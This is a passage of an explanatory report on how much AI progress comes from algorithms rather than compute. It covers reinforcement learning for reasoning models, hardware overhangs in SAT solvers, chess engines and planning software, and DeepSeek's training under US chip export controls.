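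Experiments on small models probably overestimate the value of good data. A small model has so little capacity that poor text wastes it, whereas a large model can absorb nearly everything and may run short of text if developers filter too strictly. Forethought cites a paper which claims that with enough compute, it is best not to filter at all. Small experiments can also miss the value of changes to network design, because many of these changes are meant to keep huge training runs stable, and an experiment at 10^19 FLOP doesn't measure that benefit. Patel and Han acknowledge both problems.

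Their test also starts in 2019, after the Transformer's introduction, so their result is consistent with the MIT finding that the Transformer mattered more than any other algorithmic change between 2012 and 2023 and that later refinements to it mattered little.

If data is the main source of recent gains, compute limits would hold back less of the progress, because filtering web pages and paying experts to write examples take far less compute than a frontier training run. But some of the best training data comes from larger models. Ho's essay for Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which learned from a larger model, BERT, and kept 97% of BERT's ability with about 3% of its training compute. Someone had to train BERT first, so a compute limit that applied to everyone would cut off this source of data.

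### How fast software improves each year

Estimates of yearly algorithmic progress vary widely, partly because they measure different things. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) rated 179 models on a single scale of ability and compared ability with training compute. Their estimate depends heavily on how much they assume compute improves ability. It is a 4- or 5-fold gain a year if they base that assumption on the first two generations of Meta's Llama models, and a 20-fold gain if they base it on Llama 3.1. They had too little data to test whether progress depends on the amount of compute, so they assumed that it does not.

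| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Public designs and data, small models, 2019–2025 | 1.6 | 1.5–1.65 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Selected innovations at the scale of notable models, 2012–2023 | 2.1 | 1.8–2.6 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Loss of published models, 2012–2023 | 3 | 1.5–64 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Scores on many tests | 6 | 1–50 |
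| Ho for Epoch AI, 2026 | Personal best guess for all training | 10 | 2–50 |

The ranges are not directly comparable. The range for Gundlach and colleagues reflects only their 25% change in slope, and the range for Ho's 2024 study comes from a later analysis with updated data. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that even three well-known estimates that all find 3- to 4-fold progress a year measure different things, since two concern the cost of training a model and the other the cost of running one.

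Scale-dependent algorithms have no single yearly rate of improvement, because the measured gain depends on which algorithm they are compared with. Suppose developers train the same type of mixture-of-experts Transformer every year with growing compute and invent nothing new. Their efficiency rises by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM but, by the MIT group's estimate, not at all relative to an ordinary Transformer. Applying a historical rate of threefold a year to a world with frozen compute probably overstates the progress that would come from known algorithms.

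Figures from the companies show that progress need not be steady either. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist released the company's record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated that the loss on a fixed sample of OpenAI's code fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, published his company's curve in reply. He notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that such curves leave out everything models learn from reinforcement learning after pretraining.

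A loss curve alone does not show how much of the acceleration came from software, since larger training runs also lower the loss. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), a pseudonymous LessWrong user suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of research at once to compute it had not been using. This guess draws on a remark by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, that one of the models brought together two years of research. If it is right, ideas and chips accumulated together and produced a jump, even though no law had restricted their use.

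## Reinforcement learning for reasoning, from 1992 to the reasoning models of 2024 and after

Reasoning models are language models that write out their working at length before they answer. Developers train them largely by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries something, receives a reward if it works, and becomes more likely to do it again. Ronald Williams published a simple and general rule for this in 1992, and it had changed little by September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. The method needs a model that already solves hard problems some of the time. For most of those 32 years no such model existed, and building one took far more compute than the reinforcement learning did.

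### Making rewarded answers more likely

Ordinary training compares a network's output with the desired one. For many problems, nobody can write down the best working, but it is easy to check the final answer. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, dealt with networks that choose their outputs at random, with probabilities that depend on their weights. After each attempt, the network receives a reward r, and each weight w changes by

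Δw = α (r − b) × ∂ln g/∂w

Here g is the probability the network gave the output it chose, so the last factor shows which way to move w to make that output more likely. α scales the step, and b is a baseline, such as the average reward so far. The rule makes an output more likely if its reward is above the baseline and less likely if it is below. Williams called the rule REINFORCE and proved that, on average, its changes point towards a higher expected reward.

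Suppose a model has to multiply 7 by 8, and a single adjustable number s sets its probability p of answering 56, with p = 1/(1 + e^−s). The last factor in the rule is then 1 − p if the model answers 56 and −p if it answers anything else. The model starts with p = 0.1, so s is −2.20. Let α be 1 and the baseline 0.1.

- If the model answers 56, the reward is 1. The rule adds (1 − 0.1) × (1 − 0.1) = 0.81 to s, which raises p to 0.20.
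- If it gives any other answer, the reward is 0. The rule adds (0 − 0.1) × (0 − 0.1) = 0.01 to s, which raises p to 0.101, because making a wrong answer less likely leaves slightly more room for the right one.

A language model makes a random choice for every token, and the reward comes only at the end. Williams also gave a version for this situation, which adds up the last factor over all the steps and multiplies the sum by the final reward. Every token in a successful answer becomes more likely, including the useless ones, but over many attempts the tokens that tend to lead to right answers gain the most.

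### One success in ten and one in ten million

In the example, s changes by p(1 − p) = 0.09 on average. If the model gave the right answer only once in ten million attempts, the average change would be 0.0000001, which is 900,000 times smaller. The rule would still change the model in the right direction on average, but hardly at all.

To train its reasoning model R1-Zero, the Chinese company DeepSeek sampled 16 answers to each question and compared each answer's reward with the average of the 16. If all 16 answers were wrong, none beat the average, and the model learned nothing from that question. With 32 questions at each of 10,400 steps, the run produced about 5.3 million answers.

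| Success rate | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 million |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that 16 answers include a right one | 81% | 0.00016% |
| Right answers expected in 5.3 million attempts, if the rate never improves | 530,000 | 0.5 |

At the lower rate, the whole run would probably have produced no right answers. Sampling more would be impractical, since it would take a million times as many attempts to get as many right answers as at the higher rate. The problem is less severe with real sets of questions, because some questions are easier than others, and a model that learns from the easy ones may begin to solve harder ones.

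### From human preferences to checkable answers

Before o1, developers used reinforcement learning on language models mainly to make them follow instructions and suit people's preferences, as *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (2026) recounts. InstructGPT was an example. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces how researchers developed other parts of the method during this period. In 2021 a group trained a "verifier" to pick correct solutions to school maths problems from many candidates. In 2022 others showed that large models do better at arithmetic and logic when prompted to write intermediate steps. STaR, from the same year, had a model write its reasoning and then trained it on the attempts that succeeded. This is close to REINFORCE with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure and a baseline of zero, because only successful attempts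 change the model.

The o1 models were the first to show that reinforcement learning could improve reasoning on a large scale, but OpenAI published few details of their training. DeepSeek, which was working under US chip controls, released its R1 model in January 2025 and described the method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). DeepSeek started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model trained only to predict text. It is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion weights, 37 billion of them active for each token.

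DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, the experimental version, without giving the base model any examples of reasoning to copy. The model earned a reward for correct answers, which a program checked by comparing maths results with the known solution or by running code on a set of tests. A second reward encouraged the model to keep its working separate from its answer. During training, its score on AIME 2024, a competition for strong American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew much longer, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as common.

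R1-Zero's output was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. To fix this, DeepSeek added several more stages of training, including training on examples that people had edited, and called the result R1. R1 wrote much better, but it scored 79.8% on AIME, so R1-Zero's simpler training had already produced nearly all of the gain in competition maths.

### Strong base models and weak ones

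DeepSeek's first attempts, on a model with 7 billion weights and a mixture of experts with 16 billion, made no meaningful progress on AIME. As the models' answers grew longer, they began to repeat themselves. The same approach worked on models with 32 billion, 230 billion and 671 billion weights.

DeepSeek also compared reinforcement learning with distillation, in which a smaller model learns to imitate a larger one's answers. The distilled models in the table learned from 800,000 examples that DeepSeek generated with R1, and had no reinforcement learning of their own.

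| Base model | Training | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3-Base, 671 billion weights | Reinforcement learning | 77.9% |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | Reinforcement learning | 47.0% |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | Distillation from R1 | 72.6% |
| Qwen2-Math, 7 billion | Reinforcement learning | 22.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math, 7 billion | Distillation from R1 | 55.5% |

The 32-billion-weight model had enough capacity to score 72.6%, but more than 10,000 steps of trial and error got it only to 47.0%. So a weaker model can apparently carry out much better reasoning than it can discover on its own.

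The 7-billion-weight maths model shows that the threshold depends on more than size. Its standard version scored 7.9%, and reinforcement learning nearly tripled that, although a general model of the same size had failed. Extra training on mathematical text had probably made right answers common enough to learn from. DeepSeek chose this model because it came out in August 2024, a month before o1, so it could not have learned o1's style of reasoning from the web.

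*SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) repeated the experiment on openly available base models from the Llama, DeepSeek, Mistral and Qwen families. Training on only about 8,000 maths problems improved models from all four families, including some with 7 billion weights. Several of its tests were much easier than AIME, the test DeepSeek had used to judge its early failures. So the threshold depends on how often a model solves the problems it is given, and smaller models can reach it when the problems are easier.

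### New abilities or existing ones

If the rule can only reinforce answers that the model already produces, it may not teach the model anything new. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem and counting the problem as solved if any attempt was right. A model that succeeds in 1% of its attempts at a problem has a 72% chance of solving it within 128 attempts.

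The models trained with reinforcement learning beat their base models when each had one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them on all the maths tests when each had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one test, a base model with 32 billion weights led by about nine percentage points at 128 attempts. Training had made the models more reliable on problems they could already solve sometimes, though they could no longer solve a few of these at all. Distillation, unlike reinforcement learning, extended the range of problems a model could solve.

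Lucky guesses do not seem to explain the result. For each model, Yue and colleagues read the working for the 25 school maths problems that it had solved in fewer than 5% of its attempts. The base model had reasoned correctly at least once on 24 of its 25 problems, and the trained model on 23 of its 25.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports something similar for a model with 1.5 billion weights. On 29 problems that the model got wrong before training and right afterwards, the base model solved every one when given 64 attempts at each. The paper also found that short training mostly taught the model to format its answers. Another 2,000 steps raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8% even when format did not count, so longer training also improved the reasoning.

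The best evidence that reinforcement learning can give a model new abilities comes from *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), which used a family of artificial puzzles unlike anything in the model's training data. A model with 4 billion weights solved none of them in 128 attempts each. After reinforcement learning in several stages, it solved them all. The base model may still have had a tiny chance of success, since a rate of one in 100,000 would usually look like zero in such a test. But raising that rate to 100% would count as a new ability for any practical purpose. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (October 2026) still describes the question as debated.

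If Yue and colleagues are mostly right, much of the ability of the first reasoning models came from pretraining and was already present in their base models. Reinforcement learning was still very useful, because a user with 128 different answers usually cannot tell which one is right.

### Longer answers and better data

Reasoning models also use more compute for each answer. On a set of competition problems from 2024, R1 wrote an average of 8,793 tokens of working and solved 61.8%. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model without this training, wrote 711 tokens and solved 24.7%.

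Using more computing power to answer questions does little without the training. Taking the most common of 64 answers to each AIME problem raised GPT-4o's score only from 9.3% to 13.4%. Those attempts could not build on one another, whereas R1 could go back and correct mistakes within an answer. Longer answers were also important during training. After 8,200 steps, DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of R1-Zero's answers to 65,536 tokens, and both the answers' length and the model's score jumped.

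The reinforcement learning used little new data. DeepSeek used about 80,000 questions in maths, programming, science and logic, most of them from existing exams and contests. The pretraining data was probably more important. DeepSeek-V3-Base was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, including a lot of mathematics and code. Some of the web pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek says that it did not add these on purpose, but accepts that the base model may have learned from them indirectly. Nobody could have collected such text in 2020, however much compute they had. The result for the 7-billion-weight maths model shows that o1's reasoning was not necessary, but it doesn't rule out help from earlier models such as GPT-4.

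Epoch AI cites an estimate that the early reasoning models improved results on science and mathematics tests about as much as a tenfold increase in training compute would have. The estimate leaves out the extra compute needed to generate longer answers.

### A step of nine months, then a faster pace

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines the results of many tests into one score, using the method of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Using data up to September 2026, Epoch AI found that the best score had risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for other models.

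On the day OpenAI released o1-preview, the fitted trend line for reasoning models stood at 137.3 and the line for other models at 132.6. This initial step equals about nine months of progress at the old rate, far below the ten years that would make it a large discontinuity. The faster progress that followed had a larger effect than the initial step. By June 2026 the best model scored 162.5, while the old trend would have reached only about 144, a difference of nearly three years at the old rate.

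On individual tests, the change was far more abrupt. The May 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 9.3% on AIME, o1-mini scored 63.6% that September, and the full o1 scored 79.2% in December. But competition maths suits this kind of training unusually well, because a program can check every answer.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether the acceleration was general. The index, a combined maths score, and METR's estimate of how long a task AI can complete all showed a jump followed by progress two to three times as fast. The fourth measure, based on a programming test called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML allows a model only five chances to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that developers had not targeted in training. It also had only about a year of results from before the reasoning models, so it could have missed a change. Since the other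 three measures lean heavily towards maths and programming, progress may have sped up much less in subjects where answers are hard to check.

Trend lines can't show which change caused the acceleration, because developers increased reinforcement learning, started using longer reasoning and put more compute into answers within the same few months. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI dated the acceleration to April 2024, five months before o1, but this is weak evidence that progress sped up before the reasoning models arrived. The method required the old and new trend lines to meet, so a sudden jump would have appeared as a bend at an earlier date.

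### Compute at one remove

A competent programmer with Williams's paper and a modern base model could have written a working training program, because the paper gives the rule, the baseline and the version for delayed rewards. The programmer would still have needed the idea of having the model write out its reasoning, and enough questions whose answers a program could check.

The 1992 rule, REINFORCE, is still used in nearly its original form. DeepSeek's version, GRPO, uses the average reward for a group of answers as its baseline and limits how far each step can change the model. Yue and colleagues found only minor differences between GRPO and five other current algorithms, three of which build directly on REINFORCE. All six include refinements that make training more stable, so the comparison doesn't show that the 1992 rule would have worked unchanged.

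Compute mattered mainly through the base model. R1-Zero's reinforcement learning took 101,000 GPU-hours, which DeepSeek values at $202,000. Even at the chips' full speed of about 10^15 FLOP/s, that would be under 4 × 10^23 FLOP. Pretraining DeepSeek-V3-Base took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP by the usual rule of thumb, at least nine times as much. This pretraining compute is about 1,700 times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-2, the leading language model of 2019. Anson Ho of Epoch AI thinks training a model of GPT-2's size to reason would plausibly have been a waste of time.

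A lack of compute is a less convincing explanation for the last year or two of the wait. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, 18 months before o1. If base models of that generation were already good enough, developers spent those months looking for the right training method. DeepSeek tried two more complicated methods, rewarding each step of the reasoning and searching through possible continuations as game-playing programs do, before it settled on rewarding the final answer. Running the R1-Zero procedure on a strong base model from 2022 or 2023 would show how much of the delay came from not having found the right method.

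The effect of a compute limit would therefore depend heavily on when it began. If a limit had kept base models at their 2019 level, reinforcement learning for reasoning would have looked like a failure, and researchers might have dropped it. Once a good base model existed, DeepSeek needed 512 chips and just over eight days to raise its AIME score from 15.6% to 77.9%, and developers could then train smaller models to reproduce much of the result. Developers have since used more compute for this stage. Epoch AI estimates that reinforcement learning used about 10% as much compute as pretraining for OpenAI's o3, and between 10% and 100% as much for xAI's Grok 4, so a strict limit would now prevent more of the gain than in January 2025.

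## Chess and logic solvers, where the hardware waited for the algorithm

Reinforcement learning needed large base models before it could improve reasoning. In chess, logic and industrial planning, however, existing computers could often have done far more with better programs. To tell the two situations apart, researchers can run a new program on an old machine. If it does well, the hardware was already good enough and the algorithm was missing. They can also run an old program on a new machine, and if it does well, the algorithm only needed more compute.

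### Twenty years of SAT solvers

A SAT solver (SAT is short for "satisfiability") takes a list of conditions on yes-or-no choices and looks for choices that meet them all, or proves that there are none. Engineers use SAT solvers to check chip designs, among other things. Suppose a host wants to invite Ann or Ben, or both. Carl must come if either of them does, but Ann and Carl cannot both come. A solver might start by inviting Ann. Carl then has to come, which breaks the last condition, so the solver goes back and leaves Ann out. It then has to invite Ben, and therefore Carl, which meets all the conditions.

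The leading solvers of the early 1990s roughly worked by making one choice at a time and backing up when they reached a dead end. Each extra choice can double the number of combinations, so in the worst case a computer a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more choices. In the late 1990s, solvers began to record a new rule when they reached a dead end. Suppose a solver is drawing up a guest list that can never include Ann, but it settles 50 other guests before it tries her. Each time the older method revises one of those 50 choices, it may try Ann again and fail again. The newer solver records the rule "never invite Ann" the first time.

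In *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* (2020), Fichte, Hecher and Szeider ran three old and three modern solvers on two computers. One had a 467 MHz Pentium III processor from 1999, and the other was a server bought in 2019 with a Xeon processor. Each solver had 15 minutes and 512 megabytes of memory for each of 200 problems.

| Solver | Solved on 1999 computer | Solved on 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
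| Grasp (1996) | 73 | 76 |
| zChaff (2001) | 48 | 71 |
| siege (2003) | 37 | 93 |
| Glucose (2016) | 106 | 188 |
| CaDiCaL (2019) | 98 | 190 |
| MapleSat19 (2019) | 77 | 195 |
| At least one of the three old solvers | 87 | 124 |
| At least one of the three new solvers | 124 | 198 |

On average, the new solvers on the old computer solved 94 problems and the old solvers on the new computer solved 80. Each group had 124 problems that at least one of its solvers could solve. Fichte and colleagues concluded that better algorithms had mattered at least as much as better hardware.

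The gains from software and hardware also depended on each other. On average, old solvers on the old computer solved 53 problems. New software alone added 41 and new hardware alone added 27, but together they added 138. MapleSat19, which won the 2019 contest for SAT solvers, beat Grasp by only four problems on the 1999 computer and by 119 on the 2019 one. Fichte and colleagues had no good explanation for its poor results on the old computer, but they suspected that its developers had tuned it for modern machines.

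Some old methods gained nothing from faster machines. The computer scientist Donald Knuth has written solvers in the style of different periods. His solver using the older method, which has no learning, solved six problems on the 1999 computer and four on the 2019 one. His solver with learning solved 31 on the 1999 computer and 98 on the 2019 one.

The test may have favoured the new solvers, since developers had often used this set of problems for tuning. But none of the solvers could use more than one processor core, so part of the 2019 computer stood idle. The near-tie is therefore a result for one set of problems, run on a single core.

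### A world champion's strength on a desktop computer

Deep Blue, the IBM supercomputer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had 30 ordinary processors and 480 chips designed for chess. In *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), the LessWrong user hippke asked how much of that hardware a better program would have needed. The test used Stockfish 8, a free 2016 program that evaluates positions with rules and numbers tuned by its developers, not a neural network.

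Hippke simulated old computers by limiting the number of positions Stockfish could search, since a slower machine examines fewer positions in the same time. The limited Stockfish then played thousands of games against faster copies of itself and against older programs. The results gave it a rating on the Elo scale, on which a player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 76%. Stockfish fell to Kasparov's level, about 2850, at 68 million instructions per second. A 100 MHz Intel 486, a desktop processor released in 1994, runs at about 70 million.

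A second post, *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021), replaced instructions per second with measurements of how many positions Stockfish examined on real processors. It also halved the program's thinking time again and again, with these results:

| Positions examined per move | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| 17.5 million | 3302 |
| 1.1 million | 3205 |
| 137,000 | 2977 |
| 68,000 | 2802 |
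| 17,000 | 2439 |
| 4,300 | 1903 |

Hippke now put the date at about 1997, on an ordinary personal computer. Chess programs actually reached Kasparov's level on such computers only around 2006, so the hardware was fast enough about ten years before the software was good enough.

The speeds in the second post suggest the earlier date was closer. A 75 MHz Pentium from 1995 examined 6,200 positions a second. At 22.5 seconds a move, the pace of the rating list used in the experiment, that comes to about 140,000 positions, enough for a rating near 2980. Games between copies of the same program also tend to exaggerate differences in strength, so Stockfish may lose less on a slow machine than the table indicates. The mid-1990s is a reasonable estimate, although ratings from games between programs may not match human ratings exactly, and the simulations did not reproduce the small memories of old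 computers.

In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021), Paul Christiano asked for the opposite test, running an old program on a new computer. Developers design each program for the computers of its day, so part of a new program's advantage may come from making good use of machines that its predecessors never had. Christiano's test includes that part because it measures how much more compute the old program needs to keep up on new hardware, whereas running a new program on an old computer measures only how much better it is at the old scale.

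Hippke first tried Rebel 6, a program from the 1990s, against a current version of Stockfish. Rebel lost all 1,000 games, so the gap was too large to measure. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021) therefore compares versions of Stockfish from 2013 and 2021. The older version needed about 32 times as much compute to match the newer one, while a good desktop processor had become about eight times faster at running the program. Software therefore contributed about five doublings and hardware about three. The games lasted 30 seconds or less, and the split could differ in longer ones.

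Better software depended partly on better hardware, though. Christiano notes that developers obtained some chess knowledge by running very large numbers of games or working out endgames exhaustively. The 2021 version of Stockfish also includes a small neural network, which took computing power to train. A 1994 computer could have run Stockfish 8 at Kasparov's level, but programmers in 1994 could not have tested their ideas on anything like the scale that later developers could.

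### The 43-million-fold speed-up

LessWrong's wiki illustrates a computing overhang with a production-planning problem from a 2010 report by the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. The problem would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 but took about a minute in 2003. The council credited faster computers with a 1,000-fold speedup and better algorithms with a 43,000-fold speedup. It attributed the example to Martin Grötschel, an optimisation expert in Berlin.

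The problem was a linear program, in which the goal is to find the best plan when all the costs and limits are simple sums. A factory might use one to decide how much of each product to make with limited labour and materials. The figure is based on *Computational Progress in Linear and Mixed Integer Programming* (2015), a set of slides by Robert Bixby, who co-created the commercial solver CPLEX. The slides give the times for a planning model with 401,640 constraints and 1,584,000 variables, all measured on the same 2 GHz Pentium 4.

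| Version of CPLEX | Time | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (1988) | 29.8 days | 1 |
| 5.0 (1997) | 1.5 hours | 480 |
| 9.0 (2003) | 59.1 seconds | 43,500 |

The software factor was therefore measured, but on only one problem. The 82 years was almost certainly calculated, because 29.8 days multiplied by 1,000 is 81.6 years. All three versions used the simplex method, which George Dantzig proposed in 1947, so the whole factor of 43,500 came from better implementations of an old method.

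The problem was also far from typical. In *A Brief History of Linear and Mixed-Integer Programming Computation*, Bixby (2012) averages the speedup from 1988 to 2004 over a whole set of linear programs, and finds a factor of 3,300 from software and 1,600 from machines. The gain from software was still larger, but by a factor of two instead of 43.

Progress then slowed. In *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*, Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022) found that computers had become about 20 times faster at this kind of work, while software for linear programs had become only nine times faster. Software for mixed-integer programs, in which some quantities must be whole numbers (such as the number of trucks a company sends), had become about 50 times faster.

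Even these averages depend on how researchers treat problems that the old software doesn't finish. On one set of 240 mixed-integer problems, Koch and colleagues would have found a speed-up of 37 if they stopped every run after an hour, or 335 if they stopped after a day. A heavy penalty for unfinished problems would have raised it to 8,125. They preferred to report that the old solvers, even on a modern computer, failed to solve 149 of the problems within a day, while the new ones typically solved those 149 in under two minutes.

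Planning software is also an unusually favourable case. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) reports that mixed-integer solvers doubled in speed every 13 months for 21 years on fixed hardware, the fastest progress in any related field that its authors knew of. Ho and colleagues (2024) summarise a broader survey, which found that only 30% to 43% of algorithms had improved faster than hardware on problems of moderate size.

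### Unused ideas and steady progress

Some of the gains came from ideas that had been in print for decades. Mixed-integer solvers usually start by ignoring the whole-number requirement, which can give an answer such as 3.5 trucks, and then search through the ways of rounding it. A cutting plane shortens this search by adding a condition that rules out fractional answers but no whole-number ones. Ralph Gomory published a cutting-plane method in 1957, and others added to the theory in the 1970s and 1980s, but the main commercial solvers made little use of this work until 1998. Bixby labels that year "Mined Theoretical Backlog" in a chart of CPLEX's progress.

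CPLEX became about 12 times faster on average between its 1997 and 2002 versions, according to a study that Koch and colleagues cite. The average speed-up was 528-fold on problems that had taken the old version more than 27 hours. These gains did not require new computers. A lack of computing power probably held back cutting planes at first, since a leading solver of 1956 could handle only 255 constraints. By the 1990s, the remaining step was to build them into a commercial program. Bixby suggests that further development was delayed because the existing solvers, which had barely changed since the 1970s, worked well enough.

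Chess programs and planning software mostly improved steadily, because they needed a long series of small improvements. The simple argument about hardware overhangs predicts a jump instead, when the missing algorithm arrives. But averages make the progress look smoother than it was for any one user. Koch and colleagues describe a common pattern in which a new algorithm makes an unsolvable problem solvable, and faster software and hardware then cut the solving time until the problem counts as easy.

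### What a limit on computers would have stopped

In both chess and logic solving, the machines that people already owned were enough for much of the later progress. The new solvers took an average of 104 seconds each on a modern computer to solve the 149 planning problems that the old solvers could not. On a machine 20 times slower, that would be about 35 minutes, so if governments had frozen computers at their 2001 level, most of the problems would still have become solvable, provided they fitted in memory. A freeze on chess computers in 1997 would not have stopped an ordinary desktop from reaching Kasparov's level either.

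Freezing hardware at the 1999 level would have affected SAT solvers more. By Fichte and colleagues' averages, the number of solved problems would have risen from 53 to 94 instead of to 191. If the freeze had ended in 2019, users could have gone from 94 to 191 by buying new computers. This assumes that developers restricted to 1999 computers would have written the same solvers, which is doubtful, but the example shows how a limit can create an idea overhang even in a field where algorithms matter a lot.

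A compute limit is more effective on systems trained on data than on these programs. Extra compute often does little for a weak search method. Only 14 of the planning problems took the old solvers between two hours and a day, so running the solvers for longer would have solved few of the rest. Language models improve predictably with compute, and most of their measured algorithmic gains came from changes that help more at larger scales. Better methods did help a network of fixed size in Karpathy's re-run, but most of those methods used more compute.

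The larger difference is that a solver needs compute mainly when somebody uses it, while a neural network needs most of its compute earlier, for training. Testing a trained network on an old computer can therefore be misleading. By hippke's estimate, Leela Chess Zero, a neural-network chess program, would have a rating of about 3000 on a 200 MHz Pentium, though Stockfish 8 needs only half as much compute to play that well. But nobody could have trained Leela's network on such a machine.

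A commenter on Christiano's post gives a similar example from the board game Go. KataGo, another neural-network program, plays like a strong amateur on a single processor core with almost no search, a level that older programs could not reach on large clusters. Limits on chips could prevent developers from training a system like this, but they would do much less to stop people from running it once it existed. A commenter on AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* estimates that GPT-4 took about 10,000 graphics chips to train and could run on about eight.

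## Chinese AI laboratories under US chip controls, 2022 to 2026

The United States has restricted sales of its best AI chips to China since October 2022. Chinese developers' record under those limits is the closest available test of whether restricting compute delays progress. In late 2026, their best models were roughly six to nine months behind the best American ones, although the US had seven to nine times as much AI compute. The effect of the limits is hard to isolate, because Chinese companies could smuggle or rent restricted chips, read American research and train on the output of American models.

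### The rules and their gaps

The first controls applied to chips, such as Nvidia's A100 and H100, that combined high speed with fast links to other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market. Links between H800s in the same server run at 400 gigabytes a second, compared with 900 for the H100 (Zhao, Deng and colleagues of DeepSeek, *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, 2025). The H800 does the arithmetic for AI training as fast as an H100, and Chinese companies could buy it legally for about a year.

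| Date | US action | China's access |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Bans sales of the A100 and H100 | Tighter |
| October 2023 | Extends the ban to the H800 | Tighter |
| December 2024 | Restricts the fast memory that AI chips need | Tighter |
| January 2025 | Announces caps on chip sales to most countries, but drops them in May | Little changed |
| April 2025 | Halts sales of the H20, a weaker chip made for China | Tighter |
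| July 2025 | Agrees to allow the H20 again | Looser |
| December 2025 | Agrees to allow the H200, a much stronger chip | Looser |
| May 2026 | Confirms the ban on Blackwell, Nvidia's newer generation | Unchanged |
| 19 November 2026 | Requires licences for large-scale remote use of advanced chips abroad | Tighter |

After the United States reversed course and allowed sales of the H20 chip to China, City Journal reported that none had shipped yet.

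The biggest gap in the rules was renting. For most of the four years, the controls limited which chips a Chinese company could own much more than which chips it could use. In May 2026, according to *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, there was still no limit on how much computing power a Chinese customer could rent through the cloud, even on Blackwell chips. The November rule, described in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), is meant to close this gap.

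### DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1

DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3, the model behind R1, in December 2024. V3 performed about as well as the largest version of Llama 3.1, which Meta had trained without hardware restrictions. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) reports that DeepSeek used about an eighth as many chips as Meta. The other figures come from Zhao and colleagues, *Rethinking LLM Advancement* and DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024).

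| | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 2,048 H800s | About 16,000 H100s |
| Chip-hours | 2.79 million | 30.84 million |
| Weights | 671 billion | 405 billion |
| Weights used for each token | 37 billion | 405 billion |
| Training operations per token | 250 billion | 2,448 billion |

DeepSeek used about an eleventh of the chip-hours. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* treats this as a compute-equivalent gain of roughly 11, but warns that the two projects used different chips and differed in several methods at once.

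Most of V3's saving in chip-hours came from needing about a tenth as much arithmetic per token as Meta's model. Both models trained on about 15 trillion tokens, so V3 would have taken about a tenth of the chip-hours if every chip had worked at the same rate. It actually took slightly less, which means that each H800 did roughly 10% more arithmetic per hour than each of Meta's H100s. DeepSeek's other training methods mattered mainly because they stopped the H800's slower links from cancelling out the saving.

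### How DeepSeek saved compute and memory

The saving in arithmetic came from mixture of experts, an idea from 1991 that became efficient in 2017. In most of V3's layers, a gate picks eight of 256 experts to process each token, and one additional expert processes every token.

The experts are spread over many chips, so each token's data has to travel to its experts and back. Without countermeasures, DeepSeek's chips would have spent about as long on communication as on calculation. DeepSeek reduced the cost in two ways:

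- **Limited routing.** The experts in a layer sit in eight servers, and links between servers are less than a third as fast as those inside one. DeepSeek allowed each token to use experts in at most four servers. The data crosses the slow link to each server once, then spreads over the faster links inside.
- **Overlapping work.** DeepSeek's DualPipe schedule has the chips calculate for one batch of text while they send data for another. If calculating and sending each take a second, doing them in turn takes two seconds and overlapping them takes about one.

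V3 also stores most of its numbers in 8 bits instead of the usual 16, which halves the memory and in theory doubles the speed of the arithmetic. But DeepSeek's 8-bit format cannot represent anything above 448 or much below 0.002. If one number in a long list is 44,800, the program has to divide the whole list by 100 to fit it, and an entry of 0.01 then rounds to zero. DeepSeek gave each small group of numbers its own divisor, so an outlier affects only the numbers in its group. It also moved running totals to more precise circuits at regular intervals, because the chip's 8-bit circuits added them too imprecisely. In trials, the loss stayed within 0.25% of the loss with 16-bit numbers.

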